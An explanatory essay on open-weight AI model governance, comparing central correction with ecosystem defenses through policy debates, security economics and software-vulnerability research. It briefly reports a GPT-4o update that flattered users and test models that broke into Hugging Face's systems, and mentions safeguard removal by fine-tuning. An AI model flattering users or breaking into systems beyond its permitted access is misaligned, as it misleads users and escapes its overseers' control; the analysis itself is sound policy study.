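# Whether ecosystem defenses can replace central correction of open AI models

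## What a developer can correct after release, and what open weights remove

An open-weight AI model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Most people know AI through hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers keep the parameters on their own servers and provide access through a website, an app or a programming interface. The difference matters most after release, when faults and misuse come to light. The developer of a hosted model can retrain it, add a filter, close an account or switch the model off, and the change reaches every user. The developer of an open-weight model cannot impose such changes on copies that other people have downloaded.

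Central correction means changes that a developer imposes on all users after release. Advocates of open models argue that ecosystem defenses make up for its loss. These defenses are the work of everyone other than the developer, including outside researchers who look for flaws, users who repair them, companies that put filters around the models they run, and security teams that use the same models to protect their networks. The argument has reached national politics. In July 2026, the Trump administration was weighing action against open models after Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

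### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it responds to what a user types. Training sets these numbers at great expense, but the file that holds them is easy to move. OpenAI released two open-weight models on August 5, 2025. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, which take up about 65 gigabytes and fit on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

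Releasing a model's weights discloses less than open source does in the older sense of the term, though advocates often call such releases "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders can alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

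The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The result is called a derivative, as is a model made by merging two others or compressing one, and derivatives can be altered to make further derivatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes supply chains with many stages of modification and redistribution, often across borders, that make it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. The operator, meaning whoever runs a given copy, chooses the version and the safeguards.

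Some safeguards are built into the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Other safeguards run outside the weights, such as a filter that reads each question and answer. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes this distinction and notes that operators can trivially disable the external safeguards. It still considers them worth shipping because they protect against accidents, stop unskilled abusers and give honest companies something to build on. Safeguards in the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them, sometimes by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users unintentionally weakened a model's safety training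 and standard tests didn't detect the change.

### Repair, restraint and withdrawal

Central correction lets a developer fix a fault for every user, limit misuse by monitoring traffic and banning accounts, or withdraw the model entirely. Open weights affect each of these differently.

In spring 2025, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday, April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about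 24 hours. OpenAI tentatively concluded that several changes had combined badly, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), and none of them had to install anything to get the correction.

Casper and colleagues compare this rollback with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which could not be reversed. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. GPT-4o had a known fault, whereas the gpt-oss-120b example concerns what OpenAI could have done if one had appeared. OpenAI could have published a corrected file and urged people to switch. It could also have asked Hugging Face to stop offering the old file, which the AISI researchers think would slow the spread of a bad model.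 A better replacement might have made the old model obsolete sooner. But each operator who already had the file would have decided separately whether to switch, and every derivative would have kept the fault until its maker rebuilt it.

OpenAI knew this beforehand and warned in its model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Before release, its staff therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, chemistry and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. Outside reviewers examined the method. One of them, the evaluation group METR, reported that OpenAI had adopted 9 of its 17 recommendations and had at least partly addressed the six most urgent (METR, 2025). Such a test comes close to being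 the developer's last chance to act on an open-weight model, whereas for a hosted model it is one check among several.

Restraining users depends on seeing what they do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's approach for one hosted model, Fable 5. The company does not believe it can prevent every jailbreak, or trick that gets a model past its safeguards. It tries instead to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and it monitors use so that it can shut down the ones that succeed. To do this it keeps customers' data for 30 days, a policy it admits has lost it goodwill. Other developers verify customers' identities and enforce acceptable-use rules. With a downloaded copy, the developer sees no queries and has no account to close. Casper and colleagues add that researchers lose sight of these copies too, which makes both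 the harms and the benefits of open models hard to measure.

The same Anthropic statement says that at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, the company received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026), so it moved the same day to disable both models for everyone. About two weeks later, it restored worldwide access to Fable 5 after tightening the safeguards and offering the government more early access, Fortune (2026) reported. Nobody could withdraw and restore a model this way once its weights were published. But a developer with this power can also withdraw a model mistakenly or under pressure, and Anthropic disputed the grounds for this withdrawal. It understood that the government was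 worried about a jailbreak, reviewed a demonstration, and found that it exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users for that reason.

### The case for openness

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known statement of the open-source claim in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay that accompanied a release of Meta's Llama models. Zuckerberg argued that open models should cause less accidental harm because many people can examine them, as has happened with open-source software. To limit deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg relied on a balance of power. If everyone has models of roughly the same generation, the essay argues, governments and large institutions can use their far greater computing power to hold small bad actors in check.

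A year later, Zuckerberg's position had softened. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported a new manifesto in which he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source as AI approached superintelligence. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Meta released a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg in favor of American open-source AI. The two positions are consistent if a company opens its small models and withholds its strongest.

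The industry's joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared between those two essays, on July 24, 2026. Microsoft published it, and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed by August 3. OpenAI and Google joined after the first publication, but Anthropic was notably absent, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they deny that a ban follows. They argue that defenders need models comparable in strength to the advanced AI that attackers use. They also argue that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, whereas open models allow a broad community to find weaknesses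 and develop safeguards. They cite the history of open-source software, which in their view showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

The signatories are more cautious about AI itself, writing only that its safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen the models. This caution is warranted because, after someone finds a flaw in a model and writes a remedy, the remedy still has to reach the copies that people run. The signatories do not explain how a safeguard developed by one team would protect anyone from an operator who does not want to use it.

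### The reply

AISI made the opposing case in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that organizations can host open models privately and adapt them cheaply, that some safety research is impossible without the weights, and that users can depend on an open model because no provider can change or discontinue it. But it also says that a developer who releases the weights gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model, and that these options are "lost permanently". Its concern is limited to models with dangerous capabilities, and because open models trail closed ones by months, defenders can use that time to prepare.

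Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made much the same complaint about lost control. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, answered that such scrutiny could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic sells access to closed models. Many signatories of the letter also have a commercial interest, since they sell chips, cloud services or hosting and gain business when more people run their own models.

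Amodei's fullest answer, a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, is milder than the critics' description suggests. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would achieve little, because the people likely to mount a cyberattack or a biological attack are not legitimate American businesses. Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended. The scheme would have to be global and include China to work.

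Amodei's disagreement with the letter is therefore narrower than a dispute over open versus closed models. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access and competition, but rejects the assumption that they *necessarily* make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access *necessarily* favors defenders. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and testing should settle the matter case by case.

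### Two imperfect systems

Testing before release can miss serious faults, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because the other results were favorable. It later called this the wrong decision. Because the model was hosted, the error lasted only days. In an open-weight release, every downloaded copy would have had the same fault. A scheme that relies on pre-release testing therefore depends on it most when a missed fault is hardest to undo.

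Central correction also depends on someone noticing the problem. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's staff went several days without realizing that models under internal test had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The developer must then choose to act, and its reasons may have little to do with safety. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, brought it back after some paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred it, and then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). The subscribers who had asked for it back could not keep a copy.

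A fair comparison therefore sets open models against hosted models as companies run them in practice. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* accepts that no one can monitor or moderate the downstream use of open models, and proposes measuring their marginal risk, which is the danger they add beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. The paper found that this risk was low in some cases. It has to be assessed again for each kind of harm and each generation of models, since the successor to a model that adds little beyond a search engine may add a great deal.

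### Defenses on the model and defenses at the target

Sorting ecosystem defenses by what they act on clarifies much of the dispute. A model-side defense, such as a corrected set of weights or a filter that blocks requests for malware, acts on a copy of the model or on its inputs and outputs. It works only where the operator installs it and leaves it in place. A target-side defense protects whatever an attacker might go after. Once a software company closes a security hole, no attacker can use it, whichever model found it. If a DNA supplier screens its orders, a customer with a dangerous design still has to get past the screening, even if the model that helped with the design had no safeguards.

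The advocates cite both kinds of work, usually without separating them. The letter's signatories describe model-side work when they speak of a community that examines models and develops safeguards for them. This work can substitute for central repair among willing operators, but it does nothing about an operator who is the attacker. Their claim that defenders need strong models to detect and respond to threats is about target-side work, as is Zuckerberg's argument about large institutions holding small ones in check. A security team that uses an open model to find bugs in its own software is also doing target-side work, because it is using the model as a tool to protect the software.

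Target-side defenses don't depend on the operator's cooperation, but they do require a target that somebody can protect. When a model flatters its own user into a bad decision, there is no software to patch and no order to screen. Protection also has to arrive in time. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defense against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, and Amodei's example of that case is Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

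## Whose carelessness sets the risk

Critics of open weights often argue that the risk to everyone depends on the modified copy with the fewest safeguards that people can obtain and run. If a thousand hospitals run a well-guarded version of a model and one criminal runs one with the safeguards removed, the criminal's choice decides whether an attack takes place. The argument is right about some harms and wrong about others. Telling them apart requires knowing how individuals' precautions combine to determine the safety they share, which economists have studied since the 1980s.

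### Sum, minimum and maximum

A public good, such as a flood defense, benefits everyone whether or not they help pay for it. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. In a 1983 article, Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described two other possibilities. In one example, each resident of a circular island builds a stretch of dike. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so raising the others achieves nothing. In his 1985 correction to the article, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer writes this weakest-link case as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the protection everyone gets. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, so X = max xᵢ.

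Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applied these formulas to computer security. Each person chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit, and gains v if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), which increases with F, and F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. Each person therefore tries to maximize v·P(F) − c·x.

When efforts add up, each person wants F to rise until the cost of a little more effort equals the value of the extra reliability. The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, wants the most reliability and provides all of it. The others already have more than they would have provided themselves, so they do nothing, which economists call free riding. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, any effort above the lowest is wasted, so the person with the lowest v/c sets the limit for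 the group.

Varian also worked out what happens as a group grows, if effort is harder for some people than for others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very easy, which makes a total-effort system more reliable, and someone who finds it very hard, which makes a weakest-link system less reliable. Much of the disagreement over open models reflects these two effects, because advocates think of the many people who could examine a model, while critics think of the many who could run it badly.

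Under weakest-link protection, people free-ride less when they know that their own neglect will reduce everyone's protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found, as the theory predicts, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. But the theory assumes that everyone on the island wants the dike to hold. An attacker gains when the system fails, so the attacker's v is zero or less and the attacker takes no care. The minimum is then zero, however careful the others are.

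### Finding, fixing and misusing

Discovering a particular flaw in a model is a best-shot task, because one capable person who finds and reports it is enough, and a hundred more who find it the same week add little. Publishing the weights helps because it lets the most motivated person look, wherever that person works. But the theory also predicts that many people who could look won't bother, since someone else's discovery would serve them just as well.

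Repair is more demanding, because the flaw persists until every system that runs the model has the fix. If the systems are connected, so that an intruder who enters one can reach the rest, none of them is safe until the last one is fixed. If they are separate, each unrepaired copy mainly endangers its own users, and the total damage is the sum of the damage from each copy. Many real cases fall between these two. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls one group of them "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions matter more than high ones but don't determine the outcome alone.

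Deliberate misuse takes only one operator. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analyze a contest with this structure, in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers as strong as their best. When all the attackers value success equally, in the stable outcome one of them does the work and the rest free-ride. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, applies the same asymmetry to open models and hacking, where attackers need only one successful exploit but defenders have to guard every way in.

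Removing safeguards is also a best-shot task, because attackers can free-ride on each other's engineering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts possible misusers into four levels, from ordinary users to groups with resources like a developer's. It stresses that these levels interact, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download without knowing how to modify anything.

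The note on adversaries at the end of Varian's paper bears on the claim that defenders need strong open models. In it, the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d, and they value success at v and w respectively. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make as much effort as it can while the attacker keeps attacking. A capable open model lowers both c and d, and if it halves both, the comparison comes out the same. The advocates therefore need to show that the model lowers defenders' costs by at least as large a proportion as attackers' costs.

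Legal liability can make negligent operators more careful. For weakest-link systems, Varian finds that courts should set a standard of due care and charge anyone who falls short of it. A hospital or a bank would respond to such a rule, but an anonymous attacker with a downloaded copy of the model would not.

### An example with 5,000 operators

Suppose that 5,000 operators run copies of an open model and that each has a 0.1% chance of causing one serious attack in a given year. The expected number of attacks is 5,000 × 0.001, or 5. The chance that no operator causes one is 0.999^5000, or 0.7%, so the chance of at least one attack is 99.3%. The table compares this with three other cases. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

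| Case | Expected successful attacks in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 5 | 99.3% |
| A model-side defense halves every operator's chance | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| A target-side defense blocks 99% of the original attacks | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| The same target-side defense, but each attacker tries ten times | 0.48 | 38% |

Halving every operator's chance of causing an attack prevents half the attacks, but at least one is still very likely. Blocking 99% of attacks at the target makes a successful one unlikely. The comparison is lopsided, since a model-side defense that cut every operator's chance by 99% would work just as well. But that cut is hard to achieve across all operators because a model-side defense works only for those who keep it in place.

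Suppose instead that the risk is spread less evenly, so that 4,950 of the operators would never attack anyone and the other 50 each have a 10% chance of doing so. The expected number of attacks is still 5, and the chance of at least one is 99.5%. Neither figure changes if all 4,950 harmless operators install an excellent safeguard, so the critics' argument holds exactly in this case.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that operators act independently. They aren't fully independent, since they use the same models and learn the same techniques. In an extreme case, attacks might be possible only in a year when somebody publishes a missing technique. If that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and all 5,000 operators then attack, the average is still 5 attacks a year. But the chance of at least one attack in a given year falls from 99.3% to 0.1%, and if attacks do happen, there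 are 5,000 of them in the same year.

Failures at the target can be connected too. The 4.9% figure assumes that the defense lets through one attack in a hundred at random. Suppose instead that each year it has a 1% chance of failing completely for the whole year, perhaps because every supplier relies on the same faulty screening software, and otherwise blocks everything. The expected number of successes is still 0.05, and the chance of at least one drops to about 1%, but a failure would typically let through several attacks. The example also assumes that attackers give up after one failed attempt. If each tries ten times, with the same odds each time, the chance of at least one success rises to 38%, and attackers who look for an unprotected target will do better still.

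### When the least careful copy decides

The least careful derivative matters most when a single event would be intolerable. If the attack is an engineered pandemic, lowering the chance of at least one from 99.3% to 91.8% helps little. Even the protected target may not be safe enough, since a 4.9% chance each year becomes 39% over ten years.

The argument also assumes that attackers can find and use the least careful copy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives reasons to doubt this. Attackers may not know which model is riskiest and may settle for a better-known one. They may also find it hard to switch from a hosted service to a model they have to run themselves. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which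 concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. These obstacles make the safeguards on popular models more useful than the critics' argument implies. But Williams and colleagues point out that an attacker may combine two models with different strengths, which is more dangerous than using either one alone.

The argument fails where harms are small and add up. Suppose the five attacks are frauds costing $200,000 each. Halving every operator's chance saves half a million dollars a year, and it hardly matters that at least one fraud remains nearly certain. The same is true of accidents such as bad medical advice. Williams and colleagues note that accident risks are likely to grow with the number of people exposed. If operators serving 90% of users install a fix, those users benefit even if the remaining operators never install it. For harms of this kind, the most popular derivative therefore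 deserves more attention than the one with the least careful operator.

Protection at the target also weakens the argument, and Tse and colleagues account for such protection in their proposed limits for open releases. They weigh the model's capability, its possible misusers and the settings where people will run it against what they call societal resilience, which includes secure software and DNA screening. A model can therefore be acceptable in a well-protected society but not in a poorly protected one. However, a developer who publishes weights makes them available in both, and attackers can choose to target the poorly protected society.

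### The unilateralist's curse

One party can set the risk for everyone without meaning any harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want to do good, and any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each estimates the value of the step and acts if the estimate is positive. Even if the estimates are right on average, the most optimistic member decides what happens. In one of their historical cases, many people could have imported European rabbits to Australia, and it took only Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859 because he believed a few could do little harm.

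The same formula applies as in the 5,000-operator example. If each of N people has probability p of mistakenly judging a harmful step beneficial, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose their estimates of the step's value follow a bell curve around the true value, and the harm equals one standard deviation. Each person then has about a 16% chance of judging the step beneficial. The chance that at least one of them takes it is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

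Publishing model weights fits this pattern. If ten developers have comparable models and nine of them judge publication too dangerous, the tenth can still publish, and nobody can take the weights back. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also applies in the reverse case, when a plan needs everyone's cooperation and any one member can spoil it. A safety standard that protects the public only if every developer follows it has this weakness.

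Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that people in this position should act less readily than they would on their own judgment. In one of their calculations, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation of the error. Groups can also vote, or defer to an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. A developer acting alone can also seek outside judgment. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners examined Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before the company published the weights. Such a review is a check only if the developer would withhold the model when the findings are bad.

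Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, that many advances came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong forum post, adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis as examples. It concludes that a general rule of conformity would slow progress and recommends arguing about specific harms instead. Bostrom and colleagues' own answer is that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting strong pressure to conform, but would still do harm wherever that pressure is weak.

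Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes the more useful objection for judging open models, which is that institutions often contain the curse even when no one is especially wise. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials can catch such problems. Armstrong argues that the curse matters for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and future AI falls into all three categories. A weak open model resembles the malaria drug because others can test it and a mistake does little harm, but there is no later trial to stop a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

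Two of the curse's assumptions fit AI developers badly. Developers run similar tests and read each other's results, so their errors are not independent. A tenth developer adds less danger than the formula suggests, but a shared blind spot can mislead all ten. The formula also describes people who disagree only about the common good, whereas developers publish for commercial reasons too, so calls for humility will do little to prevent a release meant to win customers.

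### What one more model adds

The harm from publishing a model also depends on what people can already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes measuring marginal risk, the danger that open models add. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the existing risk and defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase that risk, considers how easily defenses could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

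Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six was enough by itself to show an increase in risk, though Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that they were wrong. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and others could then use the fine-tuned models without any skill.

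The first verdict, from February 2024, was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defense. Both assumptions can be challenged for later models.

The approach caught on quickly, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk. But it has been harder to apply: Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones, and Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline. Closed models also carry risk, so the baseline isn't zero. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning both Llama 2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model whose developer sold fine-tuning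 access. It infers that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental weakness untouched. That goes too far, because a developer can stop selling fine-tuning for a hosted model but can't stop people from fine-tuning a model they have already downloaded.

The baseline for judging risk also moves, because each new model becomes part of it. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticized this as a comparison with a moving target and noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen companies with published safety frameworks considered their competitors' models when judging marginal risk. The researchers worry that this lets the least responsible company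 set the standard for the industry. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising in its framework that any relaxed safeguards will remain stricter than the competitor's.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, is harsher in *marginal risk is bs*. Krueger argues that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. Krueger concedes that the risks overlap, so a second cause of the same catastrophe adds little.

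That overlap can make marginal risk misleading, as the example of the 5,000 operators shows. If existing tools already lead to 4 expected attacks a year and a new open model adds 1, the chance of at least one attack rises from 98.2% to 99.3%, which looks negligible. If strong defenses had held the expected number to 0.05, the same addition would raise the chance from 4.9% to 65%. This measure therefore makes a new model look less harmful when the existing risk is higher. Counting expected attacks avoids the problem, since the model adds one expected attack in either case.

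Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of, so it can't by itself determine whether to release a model. It can still show whether withholding one would change anything, provided the baseline stays fixed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline such as the technology of 2023, which leaves out modern AI, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Under the second, every release can look safe while total risk becomes unacceptable. The paper recommends that developers disclose which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

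## How well open scrutiny finds flaws, in software and in models

Advocates of open models often point to Linux, the free operating system that runs many servers. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some experts expect open models to become safer as Linux has, with a large community finding and fixing flaws. Researchers have tested the claim that open scrutiny makes software safer for more than twenty years, with mixed results. It may not hold for models, because weights are much harder to examine than code.

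### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond famously wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Many developers at the time held a program back for six months or more while a small group looked for bugs, but Torvalds sometimes released a new version more than once a day and let users find them.

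Raymond thought this worked because users differ. Each one runs the program slightly differently and brings different skills, so a bug that baffles one programmer may be obvious to another. The searchers must communicate with whoever collects the fixes but hardly at all with each other, so many of them can work in parallel. They also select themselves, since anyone who sends in a plausible fix has probably understood the problem. Torvalds corrected this account by noting that the person who finds a bug is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is harder.

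Raymond's evidence was Linux itself, which ran for months or years without crashing although thousands of people had worked on it. That supports the law for bugs that disrupt normal use. A security flaw usually doesn't, because the program still works for everyone who isn't trying to break in. *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2015) compared 374,686 bugs with 703 security flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Ordinary bugs predicted security flaws only weakly, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most security flaws for their size. A large number of users therefore helps less with security than Raymond's argument suggests, because finding security flaws takes people who know how to attack software and choose to look.

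### Equal help for attackers

Published code helps attackers as well as defenders. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that it helps both equally under standard assumptions about software reliability. A later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, sets out the reasoning.

Testing finds the easiest bugs first. After a million hours, testers will have found most of the bugs that show up more often than once in a million hours. In a large program that has been through t hours of testing and repair, new failures therefore appear at a rate of about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was initially. If the developer hides the source code and every bug takes λ times as long to find, attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But the defenders' t hours of testing also achieve only as much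 as t/λ hours would have with the source open, which leaves more bugs for attackers to find. The attackers' rate of success is (1/λ) × K/(t/λ), or K/t, the same as with the source open.

The result assumes that bugs are numerous and independent of each other, that people find them at random, and that developers fix them as soon as anyone finds them. Anderson did not think that real software met these conditions, and meant the theorem to direct attention to the ways it departs from them, some of which favor openness. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported security flaws a year at the time, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it and should have been correspondingly more reliable. Anderson inferred that better code or better reporting was compensating for Linux's smaller number of users. Secrecy can also leave flaws undiscovered for years. The processors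 that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs attracted little outside attention for most of two decades. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Attackers also need to find only one bug, an advantage that hiding the code does not remove. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. An attacker will find one of them in about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove roughly a thousand bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 0.1%.

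For open-weight models, the weakest assumption is that developers fix a flaw as soon as someone finds it. Suppose a company builds a customer-service assistant on a downloaded model and never updates it. If the model was tested for t hours before release, an attacker who can study the weights will find ways to manipulate the assistant at a rate of K/t, where K is a constant. An attacker who can only type questions into it will find them at a rate of K/(λt). Openness therefore lets the attacker find flaws λ times faster, and the defenders gain nothing because nobody installs their fixes. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software, though the figure for models could be quite different.

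### Whether flaws run out

Scrutiny also does little good if there are so many flaws that removing some makes no difference. Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), asked whether this was true of ordinary software, starting from the choice a researcher faces after finding a flaw.

If a researcher reports a flaw, the developer publishes a fix, and attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and attack people who haven't installed the fix. These public attacks do harm C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless a criminal finds the same flaw, which has probability p. Secret attacks then do harm C_priv, and the public attacks follow. Reporting therefore reduces the expected harm only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) is greater than C_pub. For example, if secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as public ones, p has to be above 80%. In a program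 with a vast number of flaws, two people will rarely find the same one, so p will be far lower.

To estimate the supply of undiscovered flaws, Rescorla used records from a US government database for two open operating systems (FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and two closed ones (Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1). If flaws were running out, people should have found fewer as each system aged, but Rescorla found no statistically reliable decline in any of the four. Grouping flaws by the year in which they entered the software showed a clear decline for 1999 but not for 1997, 1998 or 2000. This is weak evidence that flaws don't run out, because the samples were small (39 flaws for FreeBSD, 111 for Windows NT) and the analysis could easily have missed a slow decline. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

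Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), looked for a decline in reports of security flaws in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system. A decline was most likely to appear there because the developers had long put security first. The study covered fifteen versions between May 1998 and November 2005. For each of the 140 security flaws reported in that time, they searched old versions of the code by hand to find when it was introduced. Of these flaws, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. From a model fitted to the data, they estimated that the gap between reports had grown from about 20 days to about 42, and that people had found roughly two-thirds of the old flaws by the end of the period.

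The old flaws did become scarcer, but slowly. Half of those eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years after the first version came out, even though the project's developers were unusually careful and had already carried out a thorough security audit. Ozment and Schechter also warn that they could not measure how hard people were looking, so part of the decline in reports could reflect waning interest.

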